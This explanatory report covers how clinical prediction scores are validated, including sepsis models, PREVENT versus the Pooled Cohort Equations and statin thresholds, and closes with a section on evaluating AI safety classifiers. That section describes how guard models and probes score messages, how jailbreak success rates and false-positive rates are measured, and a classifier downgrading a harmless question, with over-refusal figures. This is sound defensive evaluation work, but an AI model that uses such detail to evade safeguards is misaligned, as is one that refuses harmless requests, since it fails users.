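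Medical records omit some differences between patients. Suppose a score cannot distinguish mild cases of a disease, of whom 10% die, from severe cases, of whom 50% die. If a fifth of the patients at one hospital are severe cases, 18% will die, and if half are severe at another, 30% will die. A score calibrated at the first hospital will underestimate risk at the second, although the disease is the same in both. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) construct a similar case in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, with a gap of 9.6 percentage points. They prove that, under their assumptions, comparing records between hospitals cannot establish whether patients in the same underlying condition have the same outlook at each. Performing suitable tests on every patient can help answer that question.

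Calibration is more likely than discrimination to worsen in a new place, according to Collins and colleagues, but it is easier to fix, by recalibration. Poor discrimination requires deeper changes to the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model that predicts severe bleeding after childbirth, whose AUROC was only 0.60 when researchers tested it on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUROC to 0.75.

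### Reading clinicians' suspicions from the record

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and starts antibiotics. A model can then use those orders in the patient's record to predict sepsis. The prediction may be accurate, but it comes after the doctor already suspects sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered for the first Epic model. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated the AUROC with three different cutoffs in time:

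| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 |

The model's predictions were no better than guessing when made before clinicians acted. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

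The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is only a rough measure of how much the model relied on clinicians, because records contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Yang and colleagues also point out that an earlier cutoff changes which patients and periods are in the analysis.

The second version seems less dependent on clinicians' actions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, the AUROC did not fall, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate test as the cutoff. The model's lead over clinicians therefore depends on which order one takes as the first sign of suspicion.

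The problem extends beyond sepsis. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The models used patients' demographic details, some facts about the admission and what the hospital had charged for on the first day, but no test results, vital signs or clinical notes.

| AUROC for predicting | First-day charges | Published model using full records |
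|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Billing charges, which list what staff did, were almost as informative as the full record. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models used different patients, and some of the information in the charges comes from age and other basic facts. But the billing data is still a useful benchmark for developers, because a model that can't beat it may add little to what doctors' own actions already reveal.

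Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give an example from earlier research on white blood cell counts. On average, patients with abnormal counts were more likely to survive three years than patients whose normal counts came from tests at unusual hours. A test ordered in the middle of the night meant that someone was worried about the patient, and that worry was more informative about survival than the test result.

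A model that has learned this pattern can mislead a doctor. Suppose the doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still predict a high risk for the patient because the doctor ordered the test.

Yang and colleagues argue that the usual checks for data leakage, meaning a model's use of information that was not available at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code, don't catch this. A lactate order is already in the record when the model runs, so using it is not leakage. But the order will be missing when nobody suspects that a patient has sepsis, which is when a warning would help most. A hospital can still use such a model to sort patients whom doctors are already worried about. Some developers use staff concern deliberately. CONCERN, an early warning system that Shahin and colleagues mention, predicts deterioration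 from the way nurses document their checks on patients.

### A fair comparison between rivals

Two scores need to be tested on the same patients, because the AUROC depends on who is in the test. They also need to predict the same outcome. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The definitions identified 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, and the same model's AUROC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. Anyone comparing published figures could mistake a difference in definitions for a difference between models. Some kidney disease models use the same blood tests that define the disease, as *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* explains, so a high AUROC is not evidence that these models can predict the disease early.

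Neither score should have been built on the test patients. Collins and colleagues show why with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly fitted a model with four real predictors and ten of random noise, then tested it on the same data. In small samples, the c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to almost 1, although it was 0.815 for the whole population. Randomly setting aside some patients for testing is better, but it isn't external validation, because both groups come from the same source. Researchers can also repeat the split until they get a result they like. Ideally, people who developed neither score should run the comparison.

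Researchers comparing two scores should have the same opportunity to adjust each one to local patients, which was not the case in the comparison of the two Epic versions.

The test also needs enough events. Binuya and colleagues report a rule of thumb of at least 100 people with the event and 100 without, or preferably 200 of each. For sepsis, reaching 100 events would take about 1,600 encounters at Oregon's rate and 5,600 at MetroHealth's.

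Even 100 events leave a lot of uncertainty. If a score has an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.69 to 0.81, and the observed-to-expected ratio is uncertain by about 20% in either direction. With 200 events, the AUROC interval narrows to about 0.71 to 0.79. Testing both scores on the same people makes the difference between them more precise than either figure alone, because an unusual set of patients tends to affect both. Newer methods calculate the sample size needed for the precision researchers want.

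### Reporting rules and bias checks

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for reporting prediction models, whether built with regression or machine learning. Researchers who follow it describe the patients, predictors, outcome, sample size, handling of missing data and model performance in enough detail for others to judge the work. Those judging it can use PROBAST+AI to assess whether the choice of participants, predictors, outcome or analysis could have biased the results, and whether the study applies to the setting they care about.

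A paper can follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting standard and still describe a bad model, because reporting standards set no minimum level of performance. Bellibatlu and colleagues note this gap and propose pass-or-fail tests to fill it. One test measures the share of patients whose classification changes when a hospital adjusts the threshold. That share reached 49% in data on American diabetes patients.

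Binuya and colleagues write that reviews often find methodological shortcomings in validation studies, despite the original TRIPOD reporting guideline. Reviewers judged most of the hundreds of covid-19 models useless because researchers had built and tested them poorly, often without checking calibration.

The meta-analysis found no significant risk of bias in any study of the first Epic sepsis model, so the model's low AUROC is probably not due to poor research. There were significant concerns about bias in three of the five studies of Epic's model for unplanned readmissions.

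### Does using the score help patients?

Even an accurate score may not improve patients' health. The best way to find out is to randomise hospitals or patients to care with or without the score and compare their outcomes.

The UKGRIS trial tested whether using GRACE, a score for patients with a suspected heart attack that lacks one characteristic sign on the heart tracing, improves treatment and outcomes. It randomised 42 hospitals in England to either standard care or care guided by the score and its associated guidelines, and included 3,050 patients between 2017 and 2019 (Gale, 2025, *Effectiveness of the GRACE risk score*). Using the score did not increase the use of recommended treatments or reduce cardiovascular events at 12 months (Gale, Stocken and Aktaa, 2024, *Effectiveness of the GRACE risk score according to troponin elevation*).

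This does not mean that GRACE predicts badly. Chris Gale, who led the trial, says in the British Heart Foundation's *UKGRIS trial* that these patients generally receive good care in Britain, so a score has little to add. He thinks it could be more valuable in countries where good care is harder to deliver, but testing this would need a separate trial.

The evidence on whether the Epic models save lives is weaker. In 2021, Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic's system was linked to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis, in a sample of 11,500 patients. Without randomisation, other changes in care could explain such a link. Wong and colleagues did not design their study of the second version to measure its effect on deaths, and they call for research that measures this.

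### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Once doctors act on a score, their actions affect the outcomes that researchers later use to test it. Suppose a score assigns 100 intensive care patients a 60% risk of death and another 100 a 20% risk, and both estimates are correct under usual care. The table shows what happens if doctors change how they treat the high-risk group.

| Treatment of the high-risk group | Deaths, high-risk group | Deaths, low-risk group | AUROC |
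|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Doctors withdraw intensive treatment | 90 | 20 | 0.85 |
| Doctors add an effective treatment | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

If doctors give up on the high-risk patients, 30 more people die and the AUROC rises. A score that wrongly gave these patients a 90% risk of death would then appear perfectly calibrated. The neurocritical care score described earlier could cause this kind of harm.

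If doctors instead use the score to prevent 40 deaths, it appears no better than guessing. Accuracy can therefore fall after a hospital adopts a score because the score is helping patients, and it may stay stable because the score has had no effect. Treatments that patients start during a long follow-up, such as statins, can distort a test in the same way.

Sepsis alerts can also influence who counts as a case. Wong and colleagues used a definition that requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which can turn a flagged patient into a recorded case and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the second version's accuracy. They think the effect was limited because sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Any inflation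 would still have favoured the second version, because staff saw its alerts while the first version ran silently.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. Using the same basic definition of sepsis, they found an AUROC of 0.89, which was within the range that Wong and colleagues found. This is some reassurance that the inflation was modest, though the hospitals were different. A silent trial like this can measure a score's accuracy before anyone acts on it. Once clinicians act on the score, a hospital needs a comparison group treated without it to tell whether a patient who died was correctly identified or was harmed by the prediction.

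## How PREVENT replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations

Treatment that begins after a prediction also makes it harder to choose between scores that predict heart attacks and strokes. American doctors use such a score to decide who should take a statin, the standard cholesterol-lowering drug. In 2013, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) for this purpose. Critics said almost immediately that the PCE's risk estimates were far too high, but the equations stayed in the organisations' cholesterol guideline until March 2026, when PREVENT replaced them.

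The PCE estimate the chance of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary heart disease within ten years. *Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Models and Scores in the Era of Personalized Medicine* reports that their developers wanted to replace the Framingham score, which was based on White populations only and predicted just coronary heart disease. They fitted separate equations for each sex and race to data on more than 24,000 people. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports c-statistics from 0.71 to 0.82 in those data. The guideline recommended statins at a risk of 7.5% or more, and its authors estimated that about a third of American adults were above that threshold.

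### The complaint of 2013

Paul Ridker and Nancy Cook, the statistician who had criticised the c-statistic in 2007, warned about the equations a year before their release. When the online calculator appeared in November 2013, the two Harvard professors tested it on participants in three large studies and found that it could overestimate risk by 75% to 150% (Medical Xpress, 2013). With an error of that size, a patient with an estimate of 7.5% would have an actual risk of 3% to 4.3%.

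In their *Lancet* comment *Statins*, Ridker and Cook (2013) also objected to choosing patients for statins by risk alone. They cited two trials in very high-risk patients with heart failure or kidney failure, in which statins greatly reduced cholesterol but did not prevent events.

The two heart organisations replied that the participants in the three studies were younger and healthier than the average American. Donald Lloyd-Jones, who spoke for the equations' defenders, called the participants "a very healthy, skewed group". This is only a partial answer, because the equations already give lower estimates to people who are younger or have lower blood pressure. The argument holds only if the participants were also healthier in ways the equations don't measure, such as diet or exercise.

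Later studies mostly supported the critics. A 2014 validation used people similar to those in the original data, which should have favoured the equations. The estimates were accurate for people with an estimated risk below 7.5% but too high for those above it, the group the guideline recommended treating. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* also found overestimation among American veterans, and noted that the equations were based on people who joined studies between the late 1960s and the early 1990s. Refitting the equations to the veterans' data improved calibration.

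*Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* reported that two possible explanations could not fully account for the overestimation. Modern patients may have had fewer events because more of them took statins or had procedures to open their arteries, and studies may have missed some events.

### Building PREVENT

*Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) reports equations fitted to 3.3 million people from 25 data sets and tested on another 3.3 million from 21 others. All were adults aged 30 to 79 without known cardiovascular disease.

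PREVENT adds kidney function to the usual risk factors. Its main outcome includes heart failure, but doctors deciding on statins use a separate version that covers only heart attacks and strokes. PREVENT also accounts for deaths from other causes. Someone who dies of cancer at 70 cannot have a heart attack at 75, and a model that leaves this out will overestimate risk.

In the test data, the median c-statistic for all cardiovascular disease was 0.794 in women and 0.757 in men. The median calibration slopes were 1.03 and 0.94, close to the ideal of 1. Khan and colleagues calculated these slopes by comparing observed with predicted risk across tenths of the sample, so doubling every estimate would halve the slope. For each sex, a quarter of the data sets had a slope of about 0.81 or less, so PREVENT could still overestimate risk at a hospital that adopts it.

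PREVENT predicts risk over 10 and 30 years, but its data followed people for only 4.8 years on average. The researchers therefore modelled risk by age instead of time since enrolment. Someone who joins at 45 and leaves at 50 provides information about those five years, and other people cover later ages. Combining these periods gives an estimate of a 45-year-old's risk by age 75. This assumes that today's 70-year-olds are a good guide to what today's 45-year-olds will experience at 70.

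The team also tested three optional predictors: a urine test for kidney damage, a blood test for long-term blood sugar, and an index of deprivation by postcode. Together, they raised the c-statistic by only 0.004 in women and 0.005 in men. But the urine test made a large difference for the few people with severe kidney damage. Without it, observed risk in this group rose much faster than predicted risk, with a slope of 1.39. Adding the test brought the slope down to 1.05.

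PREVENT was also only slightly better than the PCE at ranking people by risk, with a c-statistic 0.005 higher in women and 0.010 higher in men. Razavi, Kohli and colleagues (2024), in *PREVENT Equations*, call the gain surprisingly small. They would prefer to add the coronary artery calcium score, which has raised the PCE's c-statistic by about 0.09. PREVENT's developers left calcium out because guidelines don't recommend the scan for everyone, patients often have to pay for it, and it can lead to unnecessary further tests.

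### Removing race

The PCE generally gave Black adults a higher risk than White adults with the same risk factors, but PREVENT gives both the same risk. The change was part of a wider movement to stop using race in medical formulas. Razavi and colleagues support it because race is a social rather than biological category. According to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026*, a summary for doctors, the guideline also gives the statistical reason that race did not add predictive value.

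In an earlier study, a version of the PCE without race ranked patients by risk about as well as the original, but calibration within each group is the more important test.

The evidence on calibration is mostly favourable. In *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT on 6,098 participants in MESA, a long-running, multi-ethnic American study. Among Black participants, the observed-to-expected ratio was between 0.94 and 1.11 in every risk category. PREVENT tended to overestimate risk among Chinese participants, who had only 25 events. In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) studied 361,778 primary care patients and found that PREVENT outperformed the PCE overall and across racial and ethnic groups.

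MESA participants were at least 45 when they joined, however, and Murphy and colleagues cite other research in which PREVENT underestimated risk in young Black adults. Removing race also has a drawback even where the new estimates are accurate. In MESA, the share of Black participants with a statin recommendation fell from 65.2% to 55.1% under the new score and thresholds, about twice the fall among participants as a whole. Black Americans already have higher death rates from cardiovascular disease than White Americans and are less likely to receive statins at the same level of risk. Correct estimates don't close that gap in statin treatment, and fewer formal recommendations could widen it.

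### Risk with or without a statin?

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) compared the two scores on 193,885 members of a Californian health system. They were 40 to 75 years old, had no cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and had not taken statins in the previous two years. Over the next ten years, 6,528 of them had a heart attack or stroke, or died of coronary heart disease.

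The two scores ranked patients equally well, with c-statistics of 0.725 for the PCE and 0.723 for PREVENT, but their calibration differed greatly. The table shows the patients to whom each score gave a risk between 7.5% and 10%, a different group for each score.

| Patients | PCE estimate | Observed | PREVENT estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| No statin during follow-up | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
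| Statin at some point during follow-up | 8.7% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

PREVENT was much more accurate overall, but it seriously underestimated risk among patients who never took a statin, for whom the PCE's estimates were nearly right.

This matters because a patient deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the risk without one. Suppose that risk is 10% and the drug would cut it by a quarter, to 7.5%. If half of all similar patients start the drug at the outset, 8.75% of the whole group will have an event, and a score fitted to their records will predict 8.75%. A doctor who prescribes statins only above 9% would then withhold the drug from the next similar patient because so many earlier patients had taken it. But 8.75% is the right figure for a health system estimating how many events to expect under current care.

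PREVENT includes current statin use as an input but does not separate out the effect of statins that people start later. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that relying on PREVENT alone could leave people undertreated, and suggest that the PCE's estimates are closer to untreated risk.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. They acknowledge that patients who start statins differ from those who don't. Their grouping is also a problem, because anyone who had a heart attack before starting a statin counts as untreated.

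The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of an event over ten years, and ten of them have one each year. After five years, half of the 950 people without an event start a pill that does nothing. Over the next five years, 25 of these 475 people have an event, which is 5.3%. The other 525 people count as untreated. They include all 50 people with early events and another 25 with later ones, so their event rate is 14.3%. A score that correctly gave everyone 10% would seem to overestimate risk in the treated group and underestimate it in the untreated group.

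The results for all patients avoid this problem and limit how high untreated risk could have been. If every patient had taken a statin for the full ten years, and it had cut their risk by a quarter, the observed risk without the drug would have been 10.8% instead of 8.1% in PREVENT's group, and 6.0% instead of 4.5% in the PCE's group. Only about half of all patients ever took a statin, and only 11% of those took one for more than 80% of the time. So PREVENT, at 8.6%, probably does underestimate untreated risk, but by about two percentage points at most, while the PCE, at 8.7%, still overestimate it by nearly three. The exact figures depend on how well statins work, but the PCE's apparent accuracy among untreated patients is probably due largely to how Lee and colleagues grouped them.

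A better solution would be a score that estimates risk both with and without treatment, as Lee and colleagues recommend. Until doctors have one, a slightly lower threshold can partly make up for PREVENT's underestimation.

### An NRI that counts only deaths

*External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reported a net reclassification improvement of 0.093 for PREVENT over the PCE. The study used a national health survey linked to death records, so its outcome was death from cardiovascular disease, although PREVENT also predicts non-fatal events.

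Of the 729 people who died of cardiovascular disease within ten years, PREVENT moved 48 to a lower risk category and 14 to a higher one. Of the 19,667 others, it moved 3,680 down and 795 up. The positive NRI therefore came entirely from people who did not die of cardiovascular disease, and PREVENT classified the people who did die of it worse than the PCE did.

Some of those 19,667 people must have survived a heart attack or stroke. The calculation treats them as non-events, so it counts lowering their estimates as an improvement. The researchers also used the same category boundaries for both scores (5%, 7.5% and 10%), and a score with lower estimates will move many people down whether or not it is more accurate. Even without the general objections to the NRI, this result is weak evidence of whether PREVENT would improve decisions about statins. The c-statistics from the same study, 0.890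 for PREVENT and 0.880 for the PCE, are better evidence, but only of how well each score ranks people by their risk of death.

### New thresholds for a new score

PREVENT's risk estimates are typically 40% to 50% lower than the PCE's for the same patient. Someone at 8% on the PCE might be at 4% to 4.8% on PREVENT. If doctors had kept the 7.5% threshold, that patient would have lost a statin recommendation without any change in health. Two earlier studies estimated that 14 to 17 million American adults would lose their recommendations this way.

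The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the previous guideline, from 2018, and changed the score and the thresholds together. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, summarise the new advice:

| Risk category | PCE | PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Healthy living; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 |
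| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

One could argue that the old thresholds should have stayed. At a 7.5% threshold, doctors accept about 12 unnecessary treatments for each person who would have an event, compared with 19 at 5% and 32 at 3%. If 12 was the right number, a more accurate score should have led to fewer people taking statins.

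Guideline Central lists three reasons for the new thresholds. PREVENT's estimates are lower, a threshold of 3% selects about as many adults as 5% did with the PCE, and in trials the benefits of statins outweighed the harms for people with a ten-year event rate of 3% or more. The trial evidence is the best of these reasons, because keeping the number of patients constant would be a mistake if the old number was wrong.

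Doctors who followed the old guideline were already treating people with a true risk well below 7.5%. In MESA, the number of events was only 50% to 64% of what the PCE predicted, depending on the risk category. At those ratios, a threshold of 7.5% corresponds to an observed risk of about 4% to 5%. The new threshold of 5% is therefore close to the old one in effect, though slightly higher.

### Are the new decisions better?

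Murphy and colleagues compared the two systems in MESA, using the PCE with their old thresholds and PREVENT with its new ones. Over a median of ten years, 366 of the 6,098 participants had an event. The number with a firm statin recommendation fell from 3,364 under the PCE to 3,073 under PREVENT.

| | People | Had an event |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a recommendation | 506 | 25 (4.9%) |
| Gained a recommendation | 215 | 12 (5.6%) |

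The people who gained a recommendation had only a slightly higher event rate than those who lost one. The new system flags 13 fewer people who will have an event and 278 fewer who won't. At a 5% threshold, 19 false alarms count as much as one event, so avoiding 278 of them is worth 14.6 events. This is slightly more than the 13 events no longer flagged, so the two systems have almost equal net benefit. For a doctor whose threshold is 3%, avoiding the 278 false alarms is worth only 8.6 events, so the old system has the higher net benefit.

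This fits with the c-statistics in the same study, 0.730 for the PCE and 0.727 for PREVENT. A new score that ranks people no better than the old one can't improve decisions much once both have suitable thresholds. PREVENT's advantage is that its predicted risks are closer to the observed event rates, with observed-to-expected ratios from 0.81 to 1.15, so a doctor can quote its estimate to a patient with more confidence. This comparison may be biased in PREVENT's favor, because its developers had used MESA data to build it. Many participants also started statins during follow-up, which lowered the event rates.

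The choice of PREVENT version also affects how many people are recommended a statin. Murphy and colleagues used the full version, which includes the three optional predictors. The share of MESA participants with a statin recommendation was 55.2% with the PCE and 50.4% with full PREVENT, but 54.0% with the basic version. Most of the fall therefore came from the optional predictors, although they hardly affect the c-statistic.

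Calcium scans separated participants much more clearly. Among people whom PREVENT put at low risk, 0.9% of those with no calcium in their heart arteries had an event, compared with 7.0% of those with a calcium score of 100 or more. The guideline recommends a scan as a second step when the decision about a statin is uncertain, instead of building calcium into the score.

### Three million fewer or 21 million more

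In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated the national effect from a survey of 24,199 adults. They counted everyone aged 30 to 79 who already takes a statin or would be recommended one.

Switching to PREVENT with the old 7.5% threshold would remove 10.4 million people from this group. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. With the lower threshold, the group would have 3.5 million fewer men and 0.6 million more women than before the switch.

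The net figure also obscures a large increase in eligibility among older people. The old guideline used predicted risk to recommend statins only up to age 75, but the new one does so up to 79, which adds 2.1 million people. About 94% of adults aged 76 to 79 now qualify. Diao and colleagues question this extension because trials have found less benefit from statins in people over 75, who are also more likely to be frail or to take many other drugs.

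These figures cover only firm recommendations. If people for whom a statin is "reasonable" under the guideline are also included, the total rises from 86.2 million to 107.0 million, an increase of 20.8 million. Other studies used different survey years and definitions but produced similar estimates. *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) reports an estimate of 21.5 million newly eligible people, and *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) reports one of nearly 25 million.

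Most of this increase comes from a new rule about 30-year risk. A statin is now reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3% if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. About 16 million untreated adults meet these criteria. Supporters of the rule argue that damage to the arteries depends on lifetime exposure to cholesterol and other risk factors, so starting early prevents more of it. A 40-year-old can have a very low ten-year risk because of age, and delaying treatment until that risk rises lets the damage accumulate.

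The argument is plausible, but the rule relies on 30-year estimates, which are much less well tested than PREVENT's ten-year estimates. People in the data used to build and test PREVENT were followed for less than five years on average. Lee and colleagues did not evaluate the 30-year estimates. Diao and colleagues could not, because their survey has no 30-year outcomes, and they call for external validation. This is particularly important because an error in the 30-year estimates could affect the treatment of millions of people for decades.

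### A change made for simplicity

Removing a predictor doesn't always change who gets treatment. CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives points for age and for conditions such as heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes, and one point for being female. In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology dropped the point for sex, mainly because including it made decisions more complicated than necessary, and called the new version CHA2DS2-VA.

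Under the previous European guideline, women got a point for their sex but needed one more point than men to get the same advice, so the extra point had no effect on the advice. A 70-year-old woman with no other risk factors had two points and a man of the same age had one, and the guideline advised doctors to consider a drug to prevent blood clots for both. Now each has one point, and the advice has not changed.

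## How AI safety classifiers are evaluated today

A safety classifier estimates how likely a message is to be harmful, much as a prognostic score estimates a patient's risk, and the AI system acts if the estimate passes a threshold. As in medicine, false alarms can outnumber real cases when prevalence is low. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every harmful message.

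### From a message to a score

Some classifiers read the user's request, some read the AI model's answer, and some read both. Many are themselves language models, called guard models, that give a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains how researchers turn this verdict into a probability. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score. Researchers keep only the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" and convert them into two probabilities that add up to 1. If "unsafe" scores two points lower than "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%.

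A probe takes much less compute to run. Its score is a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as Claude writes it. The second classifier updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word). The system cuts off the answer as soon as the score passes the threshold, so a single score that is too high can stop a harmless answer.

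The team set the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

When a score exceeds the threshold, the system can refuse, send the case to a human reviewer, or downgrade the service. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in Claude Fable 5, although the model later answered it normally.

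### A cheap filter and a costly one

Another option is to pass the case to a better classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer two-stage system. A probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, which reads the request and the answer together. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the language model at 45%.

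In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

The probe's threshold can be low because users don't notice when it escalates an exchange to the second stage. It also needs to be low because the second stage can't catch a harmful exchange that the probe misses. If the probe caught 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 90% of those, the system would catch 85.5%.

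Most exchanges never reach the more compute-intensive classifier, so the system needs little extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The probe and the language model also tend to make different mistakes. At the same refusal rate, the two together stopped more jailbreaks than either alone.

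### Which measures researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and record how researchers evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, was the most common measure at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. More than half of the papers at those two conferences used it. AUROC came second there and first at CHIL, a health conference. Proper measures were rare, with fewer than 15% of papers using the Brier score and fewer than 5% using log loss.

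The survey covers classifiers of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about safety classifiers. Newer evidence on safety work comes from smaller comparisons. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) looks at six published defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. Only three come with a usable false-positive rate, and each rate applies under different conditions, so a developer could not use them to choose between the defences.

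A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless text the researchers choose. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average rates of 0.01% and 0.04% for answers to public sets of maths problems, coding tasks and general questions. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The two papers tested different classifiers, so their rates are not directly comparable. But hardly any maths problems resemble a dangerous request, so a low rate on them is weak evidence that a nurse could ask about overdoses without a refusal.

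### What Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05% count

Anthropic has published refusal figures from real traffic of 0.38% for its 2025 system and 0.05% for its 2026 system. The company describes the change as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| What it counts | Extra refusals, compared with the same model without classifiers | All queries that the system flagged for refusal |
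| Traffic | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 |
| Weapons covered | Chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |

A 0.38-percentage-point increase in the refusal rate is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The figure depends on how much the classifiers are meant to block. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. An earlier prototype, which outsiders spent thousands of hours trying to break, refused about 44% of traffic.

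Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison, a production refusal rate of 0.073% for a system of the older type. The new system refuses about a third less often. Two intermediate designs refused even less often, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more compute.

Anthropic's web page describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts all queries. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the false-positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%. That is very low, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system misses.

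To test that side, Anthropic pays people to attack its systems. These attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older type. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four. The new system is probably more robust, but one success is too little data to estimate by how much. The result doesn't measure sensitivity either, because paid attackers' attempts are not a random sample of the harmful requests a company receives.

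### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate when the harmless prompts change. They set thresholds for five detectors to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat data set. Four detectors use a language model's internal signals, and the fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how unusual the wording is.

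| False-positive rate on real prompts (target 5%) | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The team had only 200 Dolly prompts for setting each threshold, so chance alone could have raised the false-alarm rate to about 9%. Most of the measured rates were higher. For MTK, thresholds set on equally small samples of real prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of prompt rather than the number of prompts.

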